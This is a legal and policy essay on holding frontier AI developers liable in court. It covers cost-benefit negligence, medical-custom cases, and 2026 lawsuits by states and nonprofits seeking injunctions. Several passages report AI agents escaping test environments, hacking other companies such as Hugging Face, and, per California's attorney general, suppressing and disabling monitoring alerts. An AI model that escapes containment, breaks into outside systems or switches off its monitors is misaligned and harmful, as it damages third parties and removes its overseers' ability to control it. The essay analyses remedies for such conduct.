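Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer tests AI agents on hacking tasks. For $2 million a year, it could have engineers watch every test and cut the connection if an agent got out. Without them, there is a 5% chance each year that agents will break into another company's systems and do $100 million of damage. With them, the chance is 1%. The engineers would therefore reduce the expected damage by 4% of $100 million, or $4 million a year. That is more than they cost, so a developer that didn't employ them would be negligent.

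In a real lawsuit the two sides would dispute the 4%, and the formula could then support either of them.

| Whose estimate | Reduction in the yearly chance of a break-in | Expected loss prevented | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expert | 0.5 percentage points | $500,000 | No |
| The example above | 4 percentage points | $4 million | Yes |
| Plaintiff's expert | 10 percentage points | $10 million | Yes |

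The disagreement gets much worse for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion and might prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than one in 1,000. If one expert puts the reduction at one in a million and another at one in ten, the expected benefit is either $1 million or $100 billion. Averaging the two doesn't help, because the average is about one in 20, so the expert with the higher estimate has effectively decided the case. If the judge finds neither estimate reliable, the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, will probably lose.

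Hand acknowledged this problem in 1949, in his last opinion to mention the test. He wrote that probability could be estimated in theory "if any statistics were available", but that "they never are". Wright's *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003) found that Hand mentioned the test in only 11 opinions and never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Other judges seldom use it either. By July 2002 the federal appeals courts had cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from the court of Richard Posner, the test's leading advocate.

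Wright also objects to the formula on moral grounds. Most people think it wrong to expose others to a substantial risk purely for your own profit, even if you expect to gain more than they expect to lose. The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. With frontier AI, developers would get much of the profit, while strangers could bear much of the harm.

The formula is still useful when a precaution takes very little effort. In the tests behind Anthropic's three break-ins, someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. Checking the connection might have taken an engineer an hour, which would be worthwhile even if the chance of an accident were tiny. That conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk, and most people would reach it without the formula. A court has much less basis for a decision when the proposed precaution is a long delay.

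### The glaucoma cases

Courts have applied Hand's reasoning well beyond shipping. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later decisions that cite his opinion, includes cases about cigarettes, an airline and an eye clinic. The eye case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), is probably the clearest American example of a court rejecting a profession's customary practice.

Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 for short-sightedness and went back many times over the next nine years. They didn't test her eye pressure until October 1968, when she was 32. They then found that she had glaucoma, which gradually destroys vision, and she had already lost most of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that young had the disease.

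A jury found for the doctors, but Washington's Supreme Court held that they had been negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and the court thought the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40. It sent the case back only to decide how much Helling should receive in damages.

The court did not apply Hand's formula. At a hypothetical $10 per test, testing young patients would cost $250,000 for each one who had glaucoma. Doctors would also have to follow up healthy patients with high eye pressure. Early treatment can save a person's sight, so the money might be well spent, but that isn't obvious. The judges had one badly injured patient in front of them, and nobody represented the thousands who would pay for tests they didn't need.

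Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute on medical negligence. The original bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in their profession, but the final version changed "practiced" to "possessed". The state's Supreme Court relied on that change in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case. Elisabeth Gates was 54, with borderline eye pressure and trouble focusing, and her doctor had not done two further tests that were cheap and safe. The court reasoned that doctors can possess skill they don't use, so the statute had not overruled *Helling*, and it ordered a new trial. Legislators who want to reverse a court therefore have to write very clearly, because the same court will interpret the statute.

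*Helling* is unusual. Pearson, in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, called it a "well-nigh universal rule" that doctors are judged by the skill and care common among reputable doctors. Some states have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, but in most of them custom still carries great weight and is often decisive. The usual justification is that doctors have specialist knowledge that jurors lack and a professional duty to put patients first. But drug companies influence what doctors learn and prescribe, so medical custom can partly reflect commercial pressure.

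AI developers, like doctors, know more than jurors, but the other reasons for letting doctors largely set their own standard of care fit developers poorly. Developers don't need a licence that a professional body can take away, and they compete to sell a product. *Operational Agency* would hold them to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. That would require more care of them than of an ordinary person, but wouldn't let them largely set the standard themselves.

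### When legislatures and higher courts push back

New Orleans and Chicago sued gun makers in late 1998, and dozens of other cities and counties followed. They argued that the companies designed guns without adequate safety features and sold them through dealers who supplied criminals. Many claimed public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and sought both money and changes to how the companies sold guns. State courts disagreed about whether this was a valid claim. The supreme courts of Ohio and Indiana let suits by Cincinnati and Gary go ahead, while the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's in 2004.

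Congress settled most of the argument in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act also required courts to dismiss suits already under way. In its findings, Congress warned of what "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might do. The statute has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception in Connecticut and won a $73 million settlement in 2022. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use it against American gun makers.

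The cities' lawsuits against gun companies left later plaintiffs worse off, because Congress responded by giving the companies immunity that also covers suits by other plaintiffs. AI developers facing a wave of lawsuits could ask Congress for similar protection.

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected, without dissent, a suit by several states, New York City and three land trusts against five power companies over their carbon dioxide emissions. The plaintiffs wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The Court held that Congress had already given the EPA power over these emissions in the Clean Air Act. That displaced a claim under judge-made federal law, even though the agency had not yet set any limits for existing power stations. The decision looks worse for the plaintiffs in hindsight, because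 in 2022 the Court cut back the EPA's power over the same kind of power station.

This precedent is a limited obstacle to AI lawsuits. Congress has not given any agency comparable power over frontier models, and the Court left open whether the states could sue under state law, which most AI plaintiffs use. A federal AI statute could create a greater obstacle if it also displaced state claims.

Oklahoma's opioid case was closer to the AI suits, because it concerned a state's own nuisance law. In 2019 a trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had created a public nuisance, and ordered the company to pay $465 million for a year of programmes to deal with the opioid crisis. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021 by five votes to one. It said nuisance law dealt with "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems", and that the company had no control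 over its pills after selling them.

That last reason applies much less to an AI company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can monitor users and revoke their access. It applies more to a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The court's reluctance to make policy, though, would apply to both.

Johnson & Johnson won the case, but earlier in 2021 it had agreed to a national settlement of similar suits, under which it would pay up to $5 billion and not sell opioids. A company facing thousands of claims may accept restrictions that some courts would have refused to impose.

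### Paying for harm and preventing it

A court that awards compensation lets the defendant decide what to do next, while an injunction takes that choice away. The tug company could have bought radios, stopped towing in winter, or carried on and paid for any further losses. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a plant near Albany sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. New York's highest court agreed that the plant was a nuisance, but let it keep running if the company paid them $185,000 for permanent damage. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, and the judges thought controlling air pollution was a job for government. A dissenting judge objected that the court was licensing the company to go on doing wrong.

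Compensation is easier for a court to get right than an injunction. The judge or jury can examine an accident that has already happened, and if they make a mistake, the company loses money but the public keeps its product. To issue an injunction, a judge has to predict what will happen, and a wrong prediction could deprive millions of people of something useful. For that reason, judges usually ask whether money would be an adequate remedy before they order anyone to stop.

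Compensation clearly wouldn't be enough after a catastrophe. A company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance, and no payment helps people who have died. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan supports negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, but warns that fear of being sued will make them less willing to investigate dangers and disclose what they find. A developer that studies a risk creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against it. Society depends on the same developers to discover most of these risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

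An injunction could fill some of that gap, but plaintiffs may struggle to get one in time. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Many state courts apply a similar test. Under Hand's formula, a one-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster can justify spending up to $1 billion on a precaution, but a disaster with those odds is not likely. A plaintiff seeking to restrict an AI developer before trial therefore has a better chance with a smaller harm that has already happened and could soon happen again, such as a break-in by AI agents during testing.

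## Lawsuits asking courts to restrict frontier AI development

Between June and November 2026, ten states and four nonprofit groups filed lawsuits asking judges to restrict how companies develop frontier AI. By mid-November there was no report that any judge had granted or refused such a restriction. The plaintiffs' claims of wrongdoing are therefore allegations, except where a company has admitted the facts.

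| Plaintiff and court | Legal claims | Alleged harm | Effect of the order on AI development | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, in a state court in Highlands County | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance and others | Injuries to ChatGPT users and others, and danger from AI agents | OpenAI could not develop models without independent guardrails and approval | Motion pending |
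| Eight other states, each in its own courts | Consumer protection | Injuries to children and adults, deception, and hacking by agents | OpenAI could not develop self-improving models unless it could ensure they shared human values | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits, in San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition | Hacking by agents and the risk of catastrophe | Five developers could not build anything more capable than their best current model | No ruling reported |
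| California, in San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Hacking by OpenAI's agents and misleading safety claims | OpenAI would have to develop and test its models safely | No ruling reported |

### Who is suing and what they want

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. His office had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of killing two people and shooting six others at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has said ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime, according to Hindustan Times. The company tried to move the case to federal court, but in September federal judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

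On September 28 Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists the six orders he wants, and only the first would restrict the development of new models in general. The other five would keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida, limit the collection of young children's data, and stop OpenAI from overstating the chatbot's safety, giving it false human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged. A judge could grant some of the six orders and refuse the rest, so a partial win for Florida might not restrict frontier development.

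The eight states that sued on October 14 were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes complaints mostly about ChatGPT, which the states accuse of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The states also blame OpenAI for agents that hacked other companies. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states want financial penalties as well as the order on self-improving models. Each state sued separately under its own law, so the courts could rule differently.

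On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to order the companies not to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best current one. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the order would also stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

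California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state suit specifically about the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Those penalties are trivial for OpenAI unless a court counts a great many violations, so a court order to change its practices would matter more.

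### Injured users and escaped agents

The suits combine two kinds of claim that need very different evidence. When a family or a state claims that ChatGPT encouraged someone to kill himself, the death has already happened, so both sides can investigate it and a jury can read the conversations. The jury still has to decide whether the chatbot's design contributed to the death and whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which can be hard when the person was already ill.

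Nobody can investigate a future loss of control the way they can investigate a harm that has already happened. Plaintiffs suing over that risk have to show what models that don't exist yet would probably do, and that the order they want would make a disaster less likely. Proof that ChatGPT gave a teenager terrible advice does little to show that the next model will escape its developer. If a judge stopped OpenAI from training models because of the teenager's case, the order would have very little to do with the wrong the teenager suffered.

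The break-ins of 2026 fall somewhere in between. They have already happened, and OpenAI admits the largest of them, but they also bear directly on future risk because the company's agents could escape from another test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it is of little use for estimating how much damage a typical incident does. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to hand over details that would help with that estimate.

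Courts issue injunctions to prevent future wrongs, so a company that has already fixed a problem has a decent argument against an injunction. In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, and the Associated Press noted that all the eight states' allegations might predate it. The states replied that the new version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of its protections didn't work as intended. A judge could settle that dispute by testing the product. It is much harder to test whether OpenAI's improved research environment would contain a stronger model that OpenAI hasn't finished training.

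### Chatbots as defective products

The claims about injured users build on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in Florida in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. The distinction matters because someone injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

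Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's answers were speech protected by the Constitution. Such a ruling would have let the company argue that most restrictions on its chatbot were censorship. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may find the decision persuasive but don't have to follow it.

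*Garcia* is much less useful to plaintiffs challenging frontier development. Garcia's son was using a finished app that the company had offered to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of experimental models, and Hugging Face was not a customer for those models. A plaintiff in Hugging Face's position would more naturally rely on negligence or nuisance than on product liability.

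### What the social-media cases add

The states can also copy recent successful lawsuits against social media companies. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in cases about harm to young users, and the Los Angeles jury also found against YouTube. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, ending another trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. The Associated Press values the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives $16.7 billion. Florida and New Mexico refused to join the settlement.

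On November 5, a state appeals court let stand an order refusing to dismiss Florida's separate suit against Meta, which is still ongoing (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*). The ruling did not decide whether Meta is liable, but it suggests that OpenAI, which faces similar claims in the same state, may struggle to end its case early.

A settlement with one AI developer could lead it to lobby for a general rule, because a company that has accepted a restriction has a good reason to want its rivals restricted too. After Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI faces around 80 injury and state lawsuits, by one blog's unofficial count, which puts pressure on it to settle even if it would win many of them.

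Still, these cases are weak support for an order to stop building new models. The states that sued Meta could point to large numbers of existing users, and the company could change how its apps treated children while still running them. None of the social-media cases required a court to do anything like what the nonprofits want, which is to stop five companies from developing better products because of what those products might do.

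### The companies' own warnings

The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence of danger from the defendants' own statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a November 10 filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

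Florida relies on more recent statements. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, warned in September that people might soon lose control of AI permanently, with catastrophic results. He called this "a meaningful risk" and did not expect OpenAI to reduce it to an acceptable level on its current course. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

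Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and these statements help show that the companies knew about the danger. After Christiano's remark, OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody there had thought of losing control of a model. His remark is also more useful to a judge than Altman's 2015 statement, because it concerns the near future and compares the risk with OpenAI's own preparations.

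But the statements are much less useful for proving how likely a disaster is. Amodei's 25% covers many ways the future could go badly, including some that don't involve a model escaping, and he didn't derive it from a measurement that an expert witness could check. Companies selling shares list almost every conceivable risk so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one, so Anthropic's insurance warning is weaker evidence than it seems. A judge also couldn't learn from any of these remarks how far the risk would fall if one company, or five, had to stop.

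The warnings can even hurt a plaintiff's case. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks, and OpenAI can answer that its executives have warned about human extinction for a decade. Bonta partly avoids this problem by relying on narrower promises, such as OpenAI's assurance that its test environments were secure and closely monitored. A judge can compare that assurance with what happened in July without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction.

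The nonprofits' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, overstates what the law prohibits. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes him saying that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows to be "unsafe in any respect". But selling cars is legal, even though carmakers know that their cars will kill people. Legality usually depends on whether a danger is unreasonable, so the plaintiffs have to explain why the danger from frontier AI is.

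### The right to sue

Judges first ask whether the law allows the plaintiff to bring the claim. The attorneys general should have little trouble, since consumer-protection statutes expressly let them sue on the public's behalf. The nonprofits face a real obstacle under California's Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has allowed private plaintiffs to sue only if they lost money or property as a result of the practice they are challenging. Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement.

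They could get around this by relying on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent its own resources, other than on the lawsuit itself, responding to a practice that threatened its mission. A child-safety group that diverted staff to warn parents about chatbots might qualify. It would then have to connect that spending to the practices it wants stopped, which mostly concern superintelligence and loss of control.

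Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers sceptical of lawsuits to prevent an AI disaster. Their scepticism seems justified for suits by the nonprofits, but less so for a suit by a state that can point to AI agents already breaking into other people's systems.

### The chance of winning

Before granting a temporary injunction, a judge also estimates who will win at trial. To win, the nonprofits must show that the developers' practices are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, ranging from deploying systems that hack other people's computers to developing artificial general intelligence at all. The hacking is much easier to challenge, because California already prohibits unauthorised access to computers, whereas no statute prohibits developing artificial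 general intelligence.

The plaintiffs can also use a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That defense might otherwise have worked well for OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the rest of their case, including any knowledge or intent that the computer-access law requires.

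The developers will presumably point out that California's legislators knew about catastrophic risk when they passed SB 53 and chose disclosure duties rather than a halt. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct that the legislature has permitted. But it also held that a statute must clearly permit the conduct, and SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework does not clearly permit dangerous tests.

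A bigger problem for the nonprofits is that California courts can decline an unfair-competition case if deciding it would mean setting complicated economic policy. An order freezing the five leading American developers would certainly set such policy. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, noted that Congress might start regulating once the Democrats take over, and a cautious judge could cite that as a reason to stay out. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says his group is only asking the court "to apply existing law", in a statement carried by Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The law exists, but no statute contains the specific rule he wants, so a judge who adopted it would be acting before legislators.

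Bonta has framed his case more carefully. His nuisance claim weighs the danger to the public against the social value of unsafe testing, rather than the value of AI, and few people would defend unsafe testing. California's courts have also been more receptive to public-nuisance claims than Oklahoma's were in its opioid case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. OpenAI will probably say that it tests models for hacking ability because the public needs to know how dangerous they are, and that no test environment is perfect. That is a fair defense of testing in general, but it doesn't explain why the tests continued after the first warning signs, if Bonta's account is right.

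### Harm that money can't repair

Most plaintiffs who want an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, which is the hardest part of the usual test. Florida argues that its attorney general doesn't have to, because the state's trade-practices statute requires only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can establish by showing that he will probably win.

California's attorney general has a smaller advantage. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a statute authorises an injunction and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh that harm against the danger to the public. A ban on training new models would surely count as grave harm to OpenAI, but an order to keep test agents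 off the internet might not.

The wider economic costs of a freeze would count as well. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A serious chance of catastrophe should outweigh a budget surplus, but a judge who can't tell whether the chance is serious will notice the certain economic costs of a freeze.

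On September 25, three days before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. An order forbidding the same training would prevent little immediate harm while the pause lasts, which makes the motion less urgent. But OpenAI decides when to resume, and judges are rightly wary of defendants who stop just before a hearing. Florida wants an independent third party to approve any restart for as long as the case lasts. I think the best argument for its motion is that a company that has already stopped training loses less from a temporary order than one in the middle of it.

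### An order that a judge could enforce

A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the order has to tell it fairly precisely what to do. The nonprofits' proposed limit is imprecise because a judge would have to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the last, and engineers disagree about how to measure that. A developer's next model might be better at coding but worse at chemistry, or it might be equally able but cost a tenth as much to run.

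The eight states' condition is worse, because there is no accepted test for whether a model shares human values. Florida's version at least gives the decision to an outside expert, but the judge would still have to choose the expert, set the standard, and deal with OpenAI's objections whenever a model failed.

California's request has the opposite weakness. According to Mint, the order would make OpenAI stop breaking the law and develop its models safely, and judges dislike orders that simply tell a defendant to obey the law. Bonta could fix this by asking for specific precautions: a test network with no route to the internet, staff who watch the agents and can shut them down, and prompt reports to his office when something escapes. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so a judge could take much of the wording from those policies. Such an order would make OpenAI keep promises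 it has already made, a far smaller step than inventing a licensing system.

Even these precautions might not be enough. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta said OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An order to monitor agents does little good if they can switch the monitoring off, so the judge would need someone to check that the monitoring worked.

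### Reach beyond the state

Florida's statute allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware doubted that the order could control model development outside Florida. A court with jurisdiction over a company can sometimes order it to change what it does elsewhere, but OpenAI would argue that neither the statute nor the Constitution lets a county judge in Florida supervise research in California. The five orders about ChatGPT users mostly avoid this problem because many of those users live in Florida.

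The California cases have a stronger legal basis. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so a San Francisco judge could regulate much of their research as local conduct. An order there could in practice set the rules for most leading American developers. It would not bind a Chinese laboratory or an American company that the plaintiffs had not sued.

### How the companies answer

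OpenAI has given the fullest public reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. In response to Florida, he said governments should set robust safety standards for the whole industry.

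The claim that every lab has the same problem is only a partial defence. It may show that containing agents is difficult and that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals. But since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have been able to find a whole industry careless, and Anthropic's break-ins don't reduce the harm to the companies that OpenAI's agents attack. The complaint about fairness has some merit as an objection to a ban on training, but little as an objection to an order to secure a test network, which OpenAI says it is doing anyway.

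OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI widely makes society more resilient. The Los Angeles Times quotes its comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without anyone banning driving. This is a reasonable argument against keeping finished models from the public, but it doesn't address a complaint about experimental models that escaped before release. The comparison also relies on seat-belt laws, which legislators had to pass.

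The nonprofits sued five developers at once, which partly addresses the complaint about singling out one company. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond. The companies could also have tried to agree among themselves to slow down, as Amodei proposed, but that carries legal risk too. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reports a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

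## The argument from legitimacy

A Florida judge might have the legal power to stop OpenAI from training new models, but many people would still object that one judge shouldn't decide a question this large. Their objection is about legitimacy rather than legal authority. A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have good reason to accept it as made for everyone, by somebody entitled to make it.

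An act can be lawful and still have a weak claim to acceptance. In many states, legislators can lawfully draw election districts so that their own party will almost certainly keep its majority, and the other party's voters can fairly object that they had no real choice. The June 2026 export order had a similar weakness because the government published no evidence and held no hearing. Even if a court had upheld the order, outsiders could only have decided whether to trust the officials.

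### Why legislators might have the better claim

The case for waiting has three premises:

1. Safety requirements for frontier AI distribute large costs and risks among millions of people.
2. Elected legislators should make choices of that kind.
3. When legislators haven't acted, their silence doesn't give anyone else permission to act.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that agencies and courts should wait.

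The first premise is easy to accept. Suppose a requirement delays every new model by six months. Developers lose revenue, and patients may wait longer for a drug that a model would have helped find. In return, people who never use AI become a little safer from hacking. Experts can estimate these effects, but whether the extra safety justifies the delay is a value judgement.

Legislators have a good claim to make that judgement because they represent both the people a rule would burden and the people it would benefit, and voters can remove them. They can also ease the burden in ways a judge usually can't, for example by funding auditors or exempting small firms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that when Congress hands lawmaking to agencies, "unelected, unaccountable officials" make vital decisions while legislators claim credit for the benefits of regulation and oppose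 its costs. *Thinking about Courts* (1980) describes a similar unease about judges, whom it calls "the least accountable of public officials".

Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, extends the argument to elected state legislators. He objects to AI statutes that California and New York passed, because he thinks representatives of the whole nation should make any law with nationwide consequences. On his view, being elected doesn't give legislators the legitimacy to pass such a law if most of the people it affects couldn't vote for them.

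### Who decides in the meantime

Doing nothing also determines who bears burdens and risks. While officials wait, developers decide how much danger other people face. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test procedures, just as Texans had none in California's AI law. Frazier himself treats inaction as a choice, writing that each day of it in Congress is "tantamount to delegating AI governance to Sacramento". By the same reasoning, if the states did nothing either, Congress would be delegating AI governance to the developers.

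A defender of waiting can answer that stopping people and leaving them alone need different justifications. In a free society people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so an official who wants to stop them has to show a right to do so. This answer is good when a developer is risking its own money or when customers have knowingly accepted the risk, but much weaker when the risk falls on outsiders who haven't accepted it.

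Still, the risks of inaction show only that somebody is already making the decision, not that an agency or a judge should take it over.

### What legislative silence means

The third premise is right that silence isn't permission, but silence isn't a prohibition either. A bill can fail because most legislators opposed it, thought existing law already covered the problem, or agreed on the goal but not on the penalties. It can also fail because one committee chair never scheduled a vote. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court gave Congress's inaction little weight because it supported "several equally tenable inferences."

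In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" might sometimes invite a president to act alone, but that a president who acted against Congress's will had the weakest claim to power. Truman, who lost the case, had used a power similar to one that Congress had declined to give presidents in 1947. Jackson was writing about legal power, but his distinction also applies to legitimacy, because an official who acts where legislators have made no decision shows them more respect than one who reverses their decision.

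Legislative silence on AI means different things in different cases. In California and New York, legislators wrote outside evaluation into a bill and later removed it, so a court that imposed the same general duty there would be restoring something the legislature had considered and dropped. Utah's safety bill died after the White House objected, so its failure is poor evidence of what most Utah legislators wanted. The FRONTIER Act is less than five months old, so the fact that it hasn't passed yet means almost nothing.

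The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against freezing state AI laws. The vote supports the states' claim to keep legislating, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular lawsuit.

### Old statutes and chosen courts

Agencies, attorneys general and judges have more democratic legitimacy than the case for waiting implies. Agencies act under statutes that elected legislators passed, and most agency heads answer to an elected president. Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general. Judges take up these questions only when someone brings a case, and they must rule once a plaintiff files a valid claim.

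But legislators who passed older statutes were not deciding how to regulate AI. Those who created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 had no view on whether AI developers should hire outside testers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives regulators clearer legislative backing, because Congress had emerging technologies in mind, though probably not public chatbots.

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who became a federal appeals judge, wrote about the gap between old statutes and present majorities in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). The book grew out of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1977, according to Law & Liberty's *Does Common Law Survive the “Age of Statutes”?* Calabresi thought American law was "choking on statutes". Legislators seldom revise their predecessors' laws, so a statute can remain in force long after it has lost majority support. He proposed that judges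 treat such a statute somewhat as they treat an outdated precedent, by updating it or pressing the legislature to reconsider it. A Minnesota legislator had introduced a bill with a similar aim in the 1970s. It would have limited how long statutes stayed immune from revision by judges.

Calabresi's argument gives officials some support for adapting old law to AI while Congress is stuck. It also weakens their easiest defence, which is that Congress voted for the law they are applying. If a statute loses its claim to obedience as the majority behind it disappears, a vote in 1914 gives an agency little legitimacy today.

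Calabresi wanted judges to update statutes openly instead of pretending to interpret them, and he titled his last chapter "The Choice for Candor". An agency that claimed that a ban on unfair practices had always required safety audits would be presenting a new decision as an old one. It would deserve more respect if it admitted that the requirement was new, explained the need for it and invited Congress to replace it. But its lawyers may want to avoid that admission, which would help the agency's opponents in court because the major questions doctrine counts against agencies that claim new powers under old statutes.

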